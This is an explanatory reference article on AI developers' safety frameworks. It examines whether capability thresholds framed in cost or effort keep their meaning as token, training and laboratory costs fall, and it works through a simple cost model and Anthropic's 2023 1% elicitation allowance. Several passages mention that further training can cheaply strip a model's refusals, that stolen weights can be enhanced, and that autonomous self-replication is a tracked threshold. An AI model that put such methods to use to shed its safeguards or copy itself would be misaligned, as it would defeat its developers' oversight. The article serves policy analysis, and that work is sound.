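# Whether AI capability thresholds defined by cost or accessible effort keep their meaning as costs change

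## Capability thresholds and the costs written into them

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. In it, the developer names abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems, and sets out the safeguards it will put in place once a model has them. Each ability described this way is a capability threshold. Most thresholds are a sentence or two of ordinary prose, and many refer to a cost or an amount of effort: the work needed to draw the ability out of the model, the money a misuser can spend, the price of doing the same thing with other tools, or the wages of people who could do the work instead. Any of these can change after the developer has settled the wording, so the same sentence may come to cover different models, or a different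 danger, from the ones the developer had in mind.

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen firms have since published their own, many after signing voluntary commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The twelve policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares also include those of smaller or less well-known developers, such as Magic, Naver and G42.

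### What a threshold triggers

Developers can tie safeguards to a model's training compute, its risk or its capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses these options. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train a model. It is easy to check, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. A risk threshold specifies a probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they limit catastrophic failures per flight hour. AI developers lack the failure records needed to calculate such a figure. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind, as a compromise that is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

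A capability threshold requires certain safeguards once a model has a specified ability. The developer must then judge whether the model is safe enough to release or train further with those safeguards in place. Before the model has that ability, the developer does not have to pay for them. The definition of the ability therefore determines when the safeguards become required, and anything that changes what the definition covers also changes that date.

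OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High must have suitable security during development and adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, the framework requires safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had classified that way.

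A second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, reached the Critical threshold within eight weeks. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that this cheaper model performs on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at one-tenth of the price per token (a token is a chunk of text that a model reads or writes). The benchmark covers office and design work, so the tenfold price gap doesn't measure what an attack costs. Terra's release does illustrate how soon a Critical ability can appear in a model sold for high-volume work such as reading invoices. The wording of the Critical threshold still dated from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite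 was under way.

Anthropic has changed what its thresholds trigger. The 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead gives two lists for each threshold. The first describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone, so crossing a threshold commits the company mainly to the first list.

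Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In an April 2026 update, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked" levels below them in some domains. These trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Threat actor, uplift, baseline, elicitation

Most misuse thresholds describe both a model and a threat actor, the person, group or state that might misuse it. Developers identify this actor through threat modelling, an exercise borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. They may start with an outcome, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, then work back through the steps it would take and ask where a model would help and who it would help. In OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, the actor is a "novice",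 meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In Anthropic's counterpart, it is an individual or group with something like an undergraduate science degree. Elsewhere it is a funded team with recent PhDs.

Uplift is how much more the threat actor can do with the model than without it. The baseline is what the developer assumes the actor already has, such as search engines, textbooks, software and perhaps other AI models. A fixed baseline uses the tools available at a set date, as when OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021. A moving baseline uses whatever is available when the developer assesses the model, and some developers include published AI models in it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, both have drawbacks. A fixed baseline gives a steady benchmark, but it ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI, and it may hold back a careful developer whose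 rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline reflects changes in the world, so one irresponsible release can shift it for everyone.

The last term, elicitation, refers to the methods testers use to measure abilities that a model may not show when first asked. Testers rephrase the task, give the model software to use, allow it more computing per attempt, or train it further on examples of the job. They may also wrap it in a scaffold, a program that lets it plan, run code and try again after a failure. Improvements of this sort, made after a model's main training and usually at a small fraction of the cost of that training, are called post-training enhancements. Outsiders can make many of them too.

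OpenAI tries to measure the full ability that the imagined adversary could extract from a model. Its testers use the strongest settings, a variant of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If the company plans to release a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone run and modify it), the tests should also include further training. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test.

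### Four places where cost enters

Cost enters a threshold first through elicitation effort, because someone has to decide how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it dropped its 2023 figure of 1% of the computing used in training and asked instead that testing "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Effort here means working time, skill and computing, and how much it yields depends on the tools available. If a free scaffold does in an afternoon what used to take a specialist team a month, an adversary can get more out of the model with the same effort.

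A threshold can also include a cost by describing the threat actor's resources. In a footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives "a program with millions of dollars available" as an example of a well-resourced team. The amount of computing that this fixed sum buys changes over time.

OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that it could not already be brought about at that scale, by that actor "or for that cost" with existing tools and without frontier AI. A lower cost alone can therefore make a harm net new. Suppose a government has long been able to carry out an attack for $10 million. If a model reduces the cost to $10,000, the same attack counts as net new at the lower price.

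Thresholds for automation compare the cost of AI with the cost of human labour. One of the two branches of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Both the cost of running the models and the cost of employing the people can change.

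Elicitation effort differs somewhat from the rest because it is part of the test, while the others describe the danger being tested for. In practice the two are hard to separate. A model that shows a harmful ability only after a million dollars of further work is dangerous in the hands of a state but not a student, so whether the model "has" the ability depends on how much work counts.

### A simple cost model

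The following model was developed for this report so that each factor can be considered separately. No developer uses it. Developers use judgement to weigh many kinds of evidence rather than applying a formula.

Take one harm, one threat actor and one AI model, M. Let C_M(t) be the lowest cost at which the actor can do the harm with model M and the tools of date t. Let C_0(b) be the lowest cost of the same harm without the model, using the tools of the baseline date b. Let B be the actor's budget. The model meets the threshold when

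C_M(t) ≤ B and C_0(b) > B.

In words, the actor can afford to cause the harm with the model but could not have afforded to without it. If the baseline is fixed, b is a past date and C_0 never changes. If the baseline moves, b is the date of each assessment, so C_0 falls whenever other tools get cheaper or better.

The elicitation effort limits what testers can know. A test that costs $50,000 and finds nothing suggests at most that C_M is above $50,000. If C_M is actually $80,000 and the actor has $100,000, the model meets the threshold even though it passed the test. For labour comparisons, the formula replaces the budget with some multiple of what people would charge for the same work, and the model meets the threshold if its cost is at most that amount.

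Suppose an actor has $100,000. When the developer releases the model, causing the harm costs $400,000 with the model and $1 million without it. The developer doesn't change the model after that, but scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper, so the cost with the model halves every year. The cost without the model either stays at $1 million (fixed baseline) or also halves every year (moving baseline).

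| Years after release | Cost with the model | Cost without it, fixed baseline | Threshold met? | Cost without it, moving baseline | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | no | $1,000,000 | no |
| 1 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | no | $500,000 | no |
| 2 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | yes | $250,000 | yes |
| 3 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | yes | $125,000 | yes |
| 4 | $25,000 | $1,000,000 | yes | $62,500 | no |

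After two years the unchanged model crosses the threshold on either baseline. It stays above the threshold on the fixed baseline, but on the moving baseline it drops back below during the fourth year, when the cost without the model falls under $100,000. Any actor with that budget can then afford to cause the harm with or without the model, so the model no longer meets the definition.

If both costs halve at the same rate, the model stays above the moving threshold for the halving time multiplied by log₂(C_0/C_M), with both costs taken at release. Here that is log₂(2.5) halving times, or about 1.3 years. The length of this period depends only on how much cheaper the model made the harm at release and how fast prices fall. The actor's budget doesn't affect it, because a smaller budget delays the start and end of the period by the same amount.

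The result depends heavily on how fast the cost without the model falls. If that cost halves only every two years, the model stays above the threshold from year two until well into year seven. If it halves every six months, it drops below $100,000 after about twenty months, when causing the harm with the model still costs about $126,000. In that case, the model never meets the threshold on a moving baseline.

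The timing also depends on how much of the cost can fall. Suppose $60,000 of the original $400,000 pays for materials and equipment whose prices don't change, and only the remaining $340,000 halves each year. The total then reaches the threshold after a little more than three years instead of two. If fixed expenses were more than $100,000, the total would never reach the threshold, however cheap computing became.

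The model assumes that skill can be bought, but some of the expertise in these thresholds may be too scarce to buy. It also omits failed attempts and the risk of getting caught. A fixed baseline can be defined in more than one way, since a developer can hold the tools of an earlier year constant and still count ordinary declines in the price of laboratory equipment, in which case C_0 falls slowly. The main result holds despite these limitations, because it requires only that costs change while the wording of the threshold stays the same.

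### Three senses of keeping a meaning

In this reference, threshold drift means such a change in what a threshold captures while its wording stays the same. In the example, the threshold widens to include a model it used to leave out when costs with the model fall, and it narrows when the baseline cost falls. Revision, by contrast, changes the wording. Anthropic amended the wording of its thresholds three times between April and July 2026 and recorded each amendment in a changelog, so anyone can compare the versions and object. Drift leaves no changelog entry, and a developer may not notice it unless someone reruns the assessment.

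Whether drift is a fault depends on what one wanted the threshold to hold steady, and there are three candidates. One might want it to capture the same models whenever somebody applies it. One might want it to mark the same level of risk. Or one might want it to trigger safeguards at the right time, early enough to be of use and not so early that the developer pays for protection nobody needs yet. (The price can be considerable: Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.)

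Compute thresholds are the clearest case of a threshold that keeps picking out the same models while the level of risk it marks changes. The amount of computing used to train a model is a historical fact, so a threshold set at a given amount will always sort existing models the same way. But as algorithms improve, models just under the threshold become more capable, and the threshold marks a higher level of danger than it did.

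The fixed baseline in the example does the reverse, sorting one unchanged model differently in year one and year two. This looks inconsistent if the aim was a stable list of models. But the baseline works well as a marker of risk, since in both years it gives the correct answer to whether $100,000 could buy a harm that it could not have bought at the baseline date. The marker is still coarse, because the answer is "yes" in both year two and year four, even though by year four the harm costs a quarter of the budget and is presumably within reach of many more people.

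When the baseline moves, people will disagree about whether the threshold still tracks risk. Someone who cares about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other tools already make possible, can defend the threshold's lapse in year four, because restricting this model would no longer prevent anyone with $100,000 from causing the harm. One objection is that the total danger has risen even though the model no longer meets the threshold. A second is that some marginal risk remains. The harm costs $25,000 with the model and $62,500 without it, so an actor with $30,000 still depends on the model, but a definition based on a $100,000 budget doesn't cover that actor. The second objection seems more damaging because it holds even for a reader who accepts the marginal view.

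A developer who tests the model only at release will correctly record in year zero that it has not crossed the threshold, but will miss the crossing two years later. Anthropic now partly addresses this by promising risk reports every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. OpenAI says it will watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess "as needed", with no fixed interval.

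For an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, even a prompt reassessment comes too late, because people who already have copies can run them without any safeguards added later. The developer would have to judge before release what it will cost to cause the harm in year two, which requires forecasting how fast C_M will fall.

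## How fast the costs have fallen, and which have not

The cost of running an AI model is the only part of C_M, the cost of causing a harm with a given model, for which forecasters have good price data. Even for this part, published estimates of the annual fall range from 40% to a factor of 900. They differ because researchers hold different things constant, and because some track the cheapest model on the market while others average over all models on sale.

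### The price of a token

Developers usually charge for use of their models by the token and quote a price per million tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how fast this price fell for a fixed level of ability. It picked a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), found the cheapest model that reached the score at each date, and fitted a line to the logarithm of that model's price. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for 12 cents per million. The fitted line for GPT-4's score shows the price falling 40-fold a year.

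Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and Epoch was unsure they would continue. Its price data end in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in the months since then. Zhu built the kind of price index that statisticians use for computers, which accounts for improvements in new products. It matches 21,024 posted prices with ability scores estimated from benchmarks, and uses a regression to estimate the monthly change in price at constant ability. By this measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the fall came in February and September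 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

The two studies' results differ partly because Epoch tracked the cheapest model, which a misuser would presumably choose, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of ability, and its price fell by only 37% a year at the lower level and 57% at the higher one. Prices per token may also have fallen faster in 2023 and 2024 than they have since.

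Zhu's data also show, importantly for C_M, that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

### From tokens to finished tasks

A misuser pays for a finished job, which costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If newer models use more tokens, the fall in the price per token overstates the saving. Epoch found that, for the models in its 2025 data, the cost of running a whole benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The widest gap among six comparisons was between a 200-fold annual fall in the benchmark cost and a 400-fold annual fall in the price per token. The difference can be much larger with reasoning models, which is why Epoch excluded them.

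*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also reports that the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

The newest models also attempt harder work. An Epoch AI commentary on the cost of running models argues that recent training methods made new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, likewise attributes the rise in cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models complete half the time, the models cost roughly 3% of what human labour would, and that this share has not increased as the models improved.

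The cost of a task also depends on how the model is set up. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared models on the same data-analysis tasks, with the models working as agents that plan and use software on their own. Coordinating several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. With a basic set-up, one run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with a model from the GLM family. This 150-fold gap doesn't account for differences in answer quality, so someone who needs Astra's ability couldn't get that saving by switching.

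The most direct measurement of cost at a fixed ability comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI written with Luke Emberson, which counts tokens as well as their price. It identifies the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, across different models and amounts of reasoning. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), OpenAI's o3 model could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's Portuguese account of the report.

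This cost fell faster than Zhu's price per token, even though it includes the extra tokens. A likely reason is that a newer model can often reach an old score with little reasoning, so it needs fewer tokens for that score even though it uses more on harder questions.

Costs also fall unevenly over time. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and just under 5-fold, respectively. Roodman and Emberson suggest, but did not test, that the first developer to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, they are most expensive when the developer runs its release tests and get cheaper fastest in the months just after.

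Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but has withdrawn the result given in an earlier version of the paper. In the revised version, the price rises or falls depending on which months are included, and every interval for the change includes zero. The data are too limited to show which is right, because they contain one token count per model, taken in the summer of 2026 and applied to all earlier months, and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in the Epoch report. Zhu's result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

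| Source | What it measures | Annual fall | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold | To early 2025 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold | To 2025 |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant ability, across the market | About 40% (1.7-fold) | January 2025 to July 2026 |
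| Zhu | Price per completed task at constant ability | Not established | April 2025 to July 2026 |
| Roodman | Full cost of the cheapest way to a fixed score | 13-fold | Since 2023 |

The 13-fold figure is based on the cheapest way to get a finished answer, which is what matters to a misuser. It may not carry over to harmful work, because exam questions and puzzles are short, developers may train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, and the cheapest model may refuse a harmful request. It seems reasonable to treat 13-fold as a fast case for the AI part of C_M and Zhu's 40% as a slow one.

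In the example from the previous section, an actor has $100,000 and causing the harm costs $400,000 at release. If the whole cost fell 13-fold a year, the actor could afford to cause the harm after about six and a half months. If it fell 40% a year, that would take about two years and eight months.

### Chips, algorithms and training

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that pace, a 13-fold saving would take more than six years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

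Better algorithms contribute more than cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score falls 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

Competition and pricing account for some of the rest, and so does developers' spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run. For instance, they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or train a model on far more data than is usual for its size. The paper cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in the computing needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. A low token price can therefore depend on very expensive training that somebody else has paid for.

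This matters for actors who might train their own model, because they would have to pay that bill themselves. Still, the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability has been falling for a long time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which discusses how such gains put abilities within reach of more actors, cites an early example. The computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, fell by 97.7%, or about 44-fold, between 2012 and 2019.

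For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that efficiency in the main phase of training has improved at close to the 3.22-fold rate it gives for running them. Multiplying that by the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar suggests that the cost of training a model to a fixed ability falls nearly 5-fold each year. Using the ends of the interval gives yearly falls of about 2-fold and 10-fold. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the developer pays ordinary chip prices and has engineers who know the latest methods.

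Meanwhile, the cost of training the most advanced models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch. A new ability will therefore tend to appear first at a company with a very large budget, and the cost of reproducing it will then fall quickly.

### Open-weight models

Most people who want to misuse a model would have no reason to train one from scratch if they could download an open-weight model and pay only for the computer and electricity. They can also train the downloaded model to stop refusing requests.

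According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. An ability that a developer first finds in a closely guarded model could therefore be running on home computers within about a year, if the lag has stayed the same and holds for that ability. Benchmarks of general ability can't confirm that the lag holds for a particular ability, because a model may match an older one on science questions and still be worse at long, practical work.

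The lag also limits how long a developer's own safeguards can keep an ability from the public. If a developer restricts a model on the day it crosses a threshold and an open-weight equivalent appears a year later, the restriction has delayed public access by a year, whatever the developer charges per token.

### Costs outside the computer

Biological harms also require laboratory work, which takes premises, equipment, materials and skilled people. Cheaper tokens don't directly lower the cost of any of these.

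The cost of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, halving about every 14 months, according to Pplware's report on Roodman and Emberson's comparison of technologies. That is much faster than the decline for lithium-ion batteries (1.16-fold a year), but far slower than the decline for AI. Sequencing is reading DNA, however, and making DNA to order, called synthesis, is a different process with a different price. A developer forecasting C_M for a biological threshold can't infer the prices of synthesis, laboratory services or equipment from the sequencing trend, and would need separate figures for each.

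Practical skill is even harder to price. People acquire much of it by repeating a procedure until it works, and an actor who hires an expert instead has to find one who is willing. Even if prices stay the same, a model could reduce the money and effort required by helping a less skilled person succeed or by cutting the number of failed attempts. Fewer failures would also save materials and laboratory time. The laboratory trial with novices, described in the section on OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, bears directly on how much models help in these ways.

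Attackers in both cyber and biology also risk getting caught, because purchases and network traffic leave traces and each additional accomplice might talk. A budget in dollars doesn't capture this deterrent, which can grow even as everything else gets cheaper if suppliers or police get better at spotting suspicious activity.

The dispute over AI prices matters more when AI makes up a larger share of the total cost. The table below shows what the same $400,000 harm would cost a year later if non-AI expenses stayed constant. Its three columns use Zhu's rate, the 13-fold fall, and the median from Epoch's 2025 data.

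| AI's share of the $400,000 | AI cost falls 40% | AI cost falls 13-fold | AI cost falls 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $256,000 | $68,000 | $47,000 |
| 50% | $320,000 | $215,000 | $204,000 |
| 10% | $384,000 | $363,000 | $361,000 |

When AI makes up 90% of the cost, whether an actor with $100,000 can afford to cause the harm within a year depends on which estimate is used. When AI makes up 10%, the estimate hardly matters, because the other expenses alone come to $360,000.

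### Why C_M and C_0 can fall at different speeds

C_M refers to one model, but most of the fall in AI prices comes from new models replacing old ones. If the price of a model already on sale drops by only 7% a year, C_M will fall mainly because people find better ways to use that model. For an open-weight model, cheaper chips and more efficient software for running it also lower C_M.

When a developer assesses a new model with the same ability as an old one, the 13-fold fall means that the new model's C_M starts much lower. A threshold that includes a budget can therefore exclude an expensive model but cover its cheaper successor, even though the successor can't do anything new.

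C_0, the cost without the model, stays constant or falls slowly with the price of laboratory work and labour if the baseline is fixed. If the baseline is updated to include other AI models, C_0 can fall much faster than C_M, the cost with the model, because each cheaper rival lowers C_0.

Suppose a harm costs $80,000 with a newly released model and $1 million without it (C_0), and the actor again has $100,000. The model meets the threshold on the day of its release. The cost with the model then stays at $80,000, while competing models reduce C_0 13-fold a year. After about eleven months, C_0 drops below $100,000, and the model no longer meets the threshold on a moving baseline, though it still does on a fixed one.

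This pattern is most plausible in cyber, where much of the work happens on computers and AI can make up a large share of both costs. A cyber assessment could be out of date within months. The section on cyber thresholds covers what an attack costs.

In biology, C_M and C_0 both include laboratory costs. If the two routes need the same laboratory work, a fall in laboratory prices would lower both by the same number of dollars. C_M could then fall below the actor's budget without any change to the model. On a fixed baseline, whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on whether the developer has frozen only the tools of the baseline year or their prices as well.

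## Anthropic's 2023 allowance of 1% of training cost

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, quantified elicitation effort. This makes it a good case for working out how falling costs affect an already released model.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model belonged at level 3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allowed. Other companies' language models didn't count towards this baseline. A model also belonged at level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic had to secure a level 3 model well enough that non-state attackers would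 be unlikely to steal it, and couldn't release it until experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed.

A model reached level 3 if it had either ability or could gain one through post-training techniques "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". Anthropic counted the best techniques it knew of at the time, including further training, scaffolds, tools and better prompts.

The clause dealt with the theft of a model's weights. A thief can improve the model cheaply, because the developer has already paid for the expensive part, and can also undo some of the developer's safety work. Anthropic thought that further training could almost certainly remove a model's trained-in refusals for less than 1% of the training cost, so it ignored refusals when assigning a level and considered them only later, when judging whether a release was safe. It also saw a small risk that a stolen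 level 3 model could survive and spread after new post-training techniques appeared, because nobody could estimate well how much those techniques would add to a model's abilities.

### What 1% buys

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. The 1% allowance is $500,000 for a model that cost that much to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion.

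A thief's budget doesn't depend on how much the developer spent on training. A thief with $2 million could pay for a dangerous $1.5 million enhancement to the $50 million model, but that model would stay at level 2. If a dangerous enhancement to the $1 billion model cost $8 million, the model would be at level 3 even though the same thief couldn't pay for the enhancement. The allowance equals this thief's budget only for a model that cost $200 million to train.

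The next table shows a hypothetical case in which each model stays the same, but the cost of the enhancement it needs starts at $2 million at release and halves every year.

| Training cost | Allowance | When the enhancement fits the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $200,000 | after about 3 years and 4 months |
| $50 million | $500,000 | after 2 years |
| $100 million | $1 million | after 1 year |
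| $1 billion | $10 million | at release |

So the $100 million model would belong at level 2 on release and at level 3 a year later.

Cheaper training has the opposite effect. Suppose that on the day the $100 million model reaches level 3, another developer releases an equally able one that cost only $20 million to train, about what one would expect from the nearly 5-fold yearly fall estimated in the previous section. The enhancement now costs $1 million for either model, and a thief would gain the same ability from either. But the newer model has an allowance of only $200,000, so it stays at level 2 for more than two further years. The test was therefore easier for developers who trained more efficiently. This bias disappears only if the price of enhancements falls as fast as the price of training.

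The effect of the allowance also depends on whether "cost" means money or computing. The 2023 text uses the phrase "training cost", while Anthropic later described the same rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation". If the allowance is in dollars, as in the table, cheaper chips help to bring an enhancement within it. If it is an amount of computing, chip prices have no effect, and only better techniques can bring an enhancement within it. Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year would account for most of the yearly halving, leaving better techniques to supply the remaining factor of about 1.34. On those figures, the $100 million model would cross the threshold after two years and four months under a computing allowance, instead of one year under a dollar allowance. A computing allowance is steadier, but it doesn't reflect how falling chip prices make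 enhancements cheaper for thieves.

### How much enhancements add

Whether 1% was a generous allowance depends on how much a small sum can improve a finished model. Three months after the policy came out, Davidson and colleagues reviewed published enhancements and, because the papers used different benchmarks, converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the enhancement, and a plain model would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

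One example is Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing to train. The extra training cost about 0.1% of the original, but it improved results on those benchmarks as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing would have. It brought no significant gain on translation, even though the model had a translation tool.

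Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Of the techniques with cost estimates in the review, only three could exceed 1%: further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers (about 10%), adding a system that looks up similar text (up to 3.3%), and training a small model on a larger one's explanations (about 2.5%). Anthropic's 1% allowance was therefore large enough in 2023 for nearly every enhancement researchers knew how to make.

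These percentages leave out some expenses. Several techniques make the model much more expensive to run. One multiplies the running cost by 200 because the model writes 100 answers and a second model picks the best. That matters little to a thief with a single task, since running a model for one user costs almost nothing compared with training it. Labour can matter more, as with one technique that used only about 0.001% of the training computing but relied on 800,000 human judgements about single steps in mathematical solutions. The review estimates that these judgements took thousands of hours or more.

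The estimates of these gains are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds drawn from other people's papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique did well. Most enhancements helped with only some kinds of task, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains from separate enhancements don't multiply when combined. The measure also doesn't work when a plain model can't do the task at all, as with browsing the web, so the review gives no figure for many scaffolds. It covers models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and developers now build many of these techniques into their products.

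More recent studies still find cheap gains. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports a 40% improvement in a model's hacking ability from eight hours of computing on a graphics processor, for less than $36. The 1% allowance on a model that cost $50 million to train is $500,000, almost 14,000 times as much. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the model can check whether an attempt succeeded and learn from its own successes, so the attacker doesn't need to be an expert. A 40% improvement on a weak starting point may still leave a model far from any threshold, but the low price suggests that cost would deter very few attackers.

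How much scaffolding helps a model seems to depend a good deal on how well the model does without it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems wrote scaffolds for other models, which then took tests that included reasoning about what people know and believe. The average score of GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.488 to 0.750. Gemini-3.5-flash rose from 0.761 to 0.871, with nearly all of the gain on one benchmark and some losses on tasks it already did well. *AI4AI at Test-Time* concludes that scaffolding mostly recovers competence that a model has but doesn't use reliably. The two gains are closer as a share of errors, since scaffolding removed 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 46% of Gemini-3.5-flash's. The comparison covers only two models, from different developers, so it can't show much about stronger models in general.

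Another argument is that scaffolds are losing their value. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning work, suggests that developers now train models directly on long tasks with real tools. The models would then learn to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which scaffolds used to do for them. The paper leaves this hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, a release test of such a model should more closely match what outsiders will later get the model to do. This would presumably hold only for skills the developer had trained, and a developer has little reason to train a model to make weapons.

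*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) has evidence for both views. In its experiments with coding agents, the choice of model mattered most among the factors varied, accounting for about half of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. But the paper argues that rewriting the scaffold between two assessments can extend what an unchanged model can do.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty, because anyone can improve their results by paying for longer reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on how they account for post-training enhancements, and gave one framework 25%. Its developer had promised to test models with the tools and scaffolds that a given threat actor might use, and had considered that AI research done by AI could produce unexpected enhancements. The framework lost marks partly because it didn't explain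 how the risk changes when a user can buy more computing per task.

### The buffer and the test schedule

In 2023, Anthropic added a safety margin because it expected both training and enhancements to keep improving its models. It measured the margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. For example, using twice the computing with methods that are twice as efficient increases effective compute fourfold.

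Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from further training and tools. It aimed to set the warning level on these tests a factor of 6 in effective compute below the level of real concern. This buffer had to be larger than the fourfold test interval so that training could continue while the testers worked. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern.

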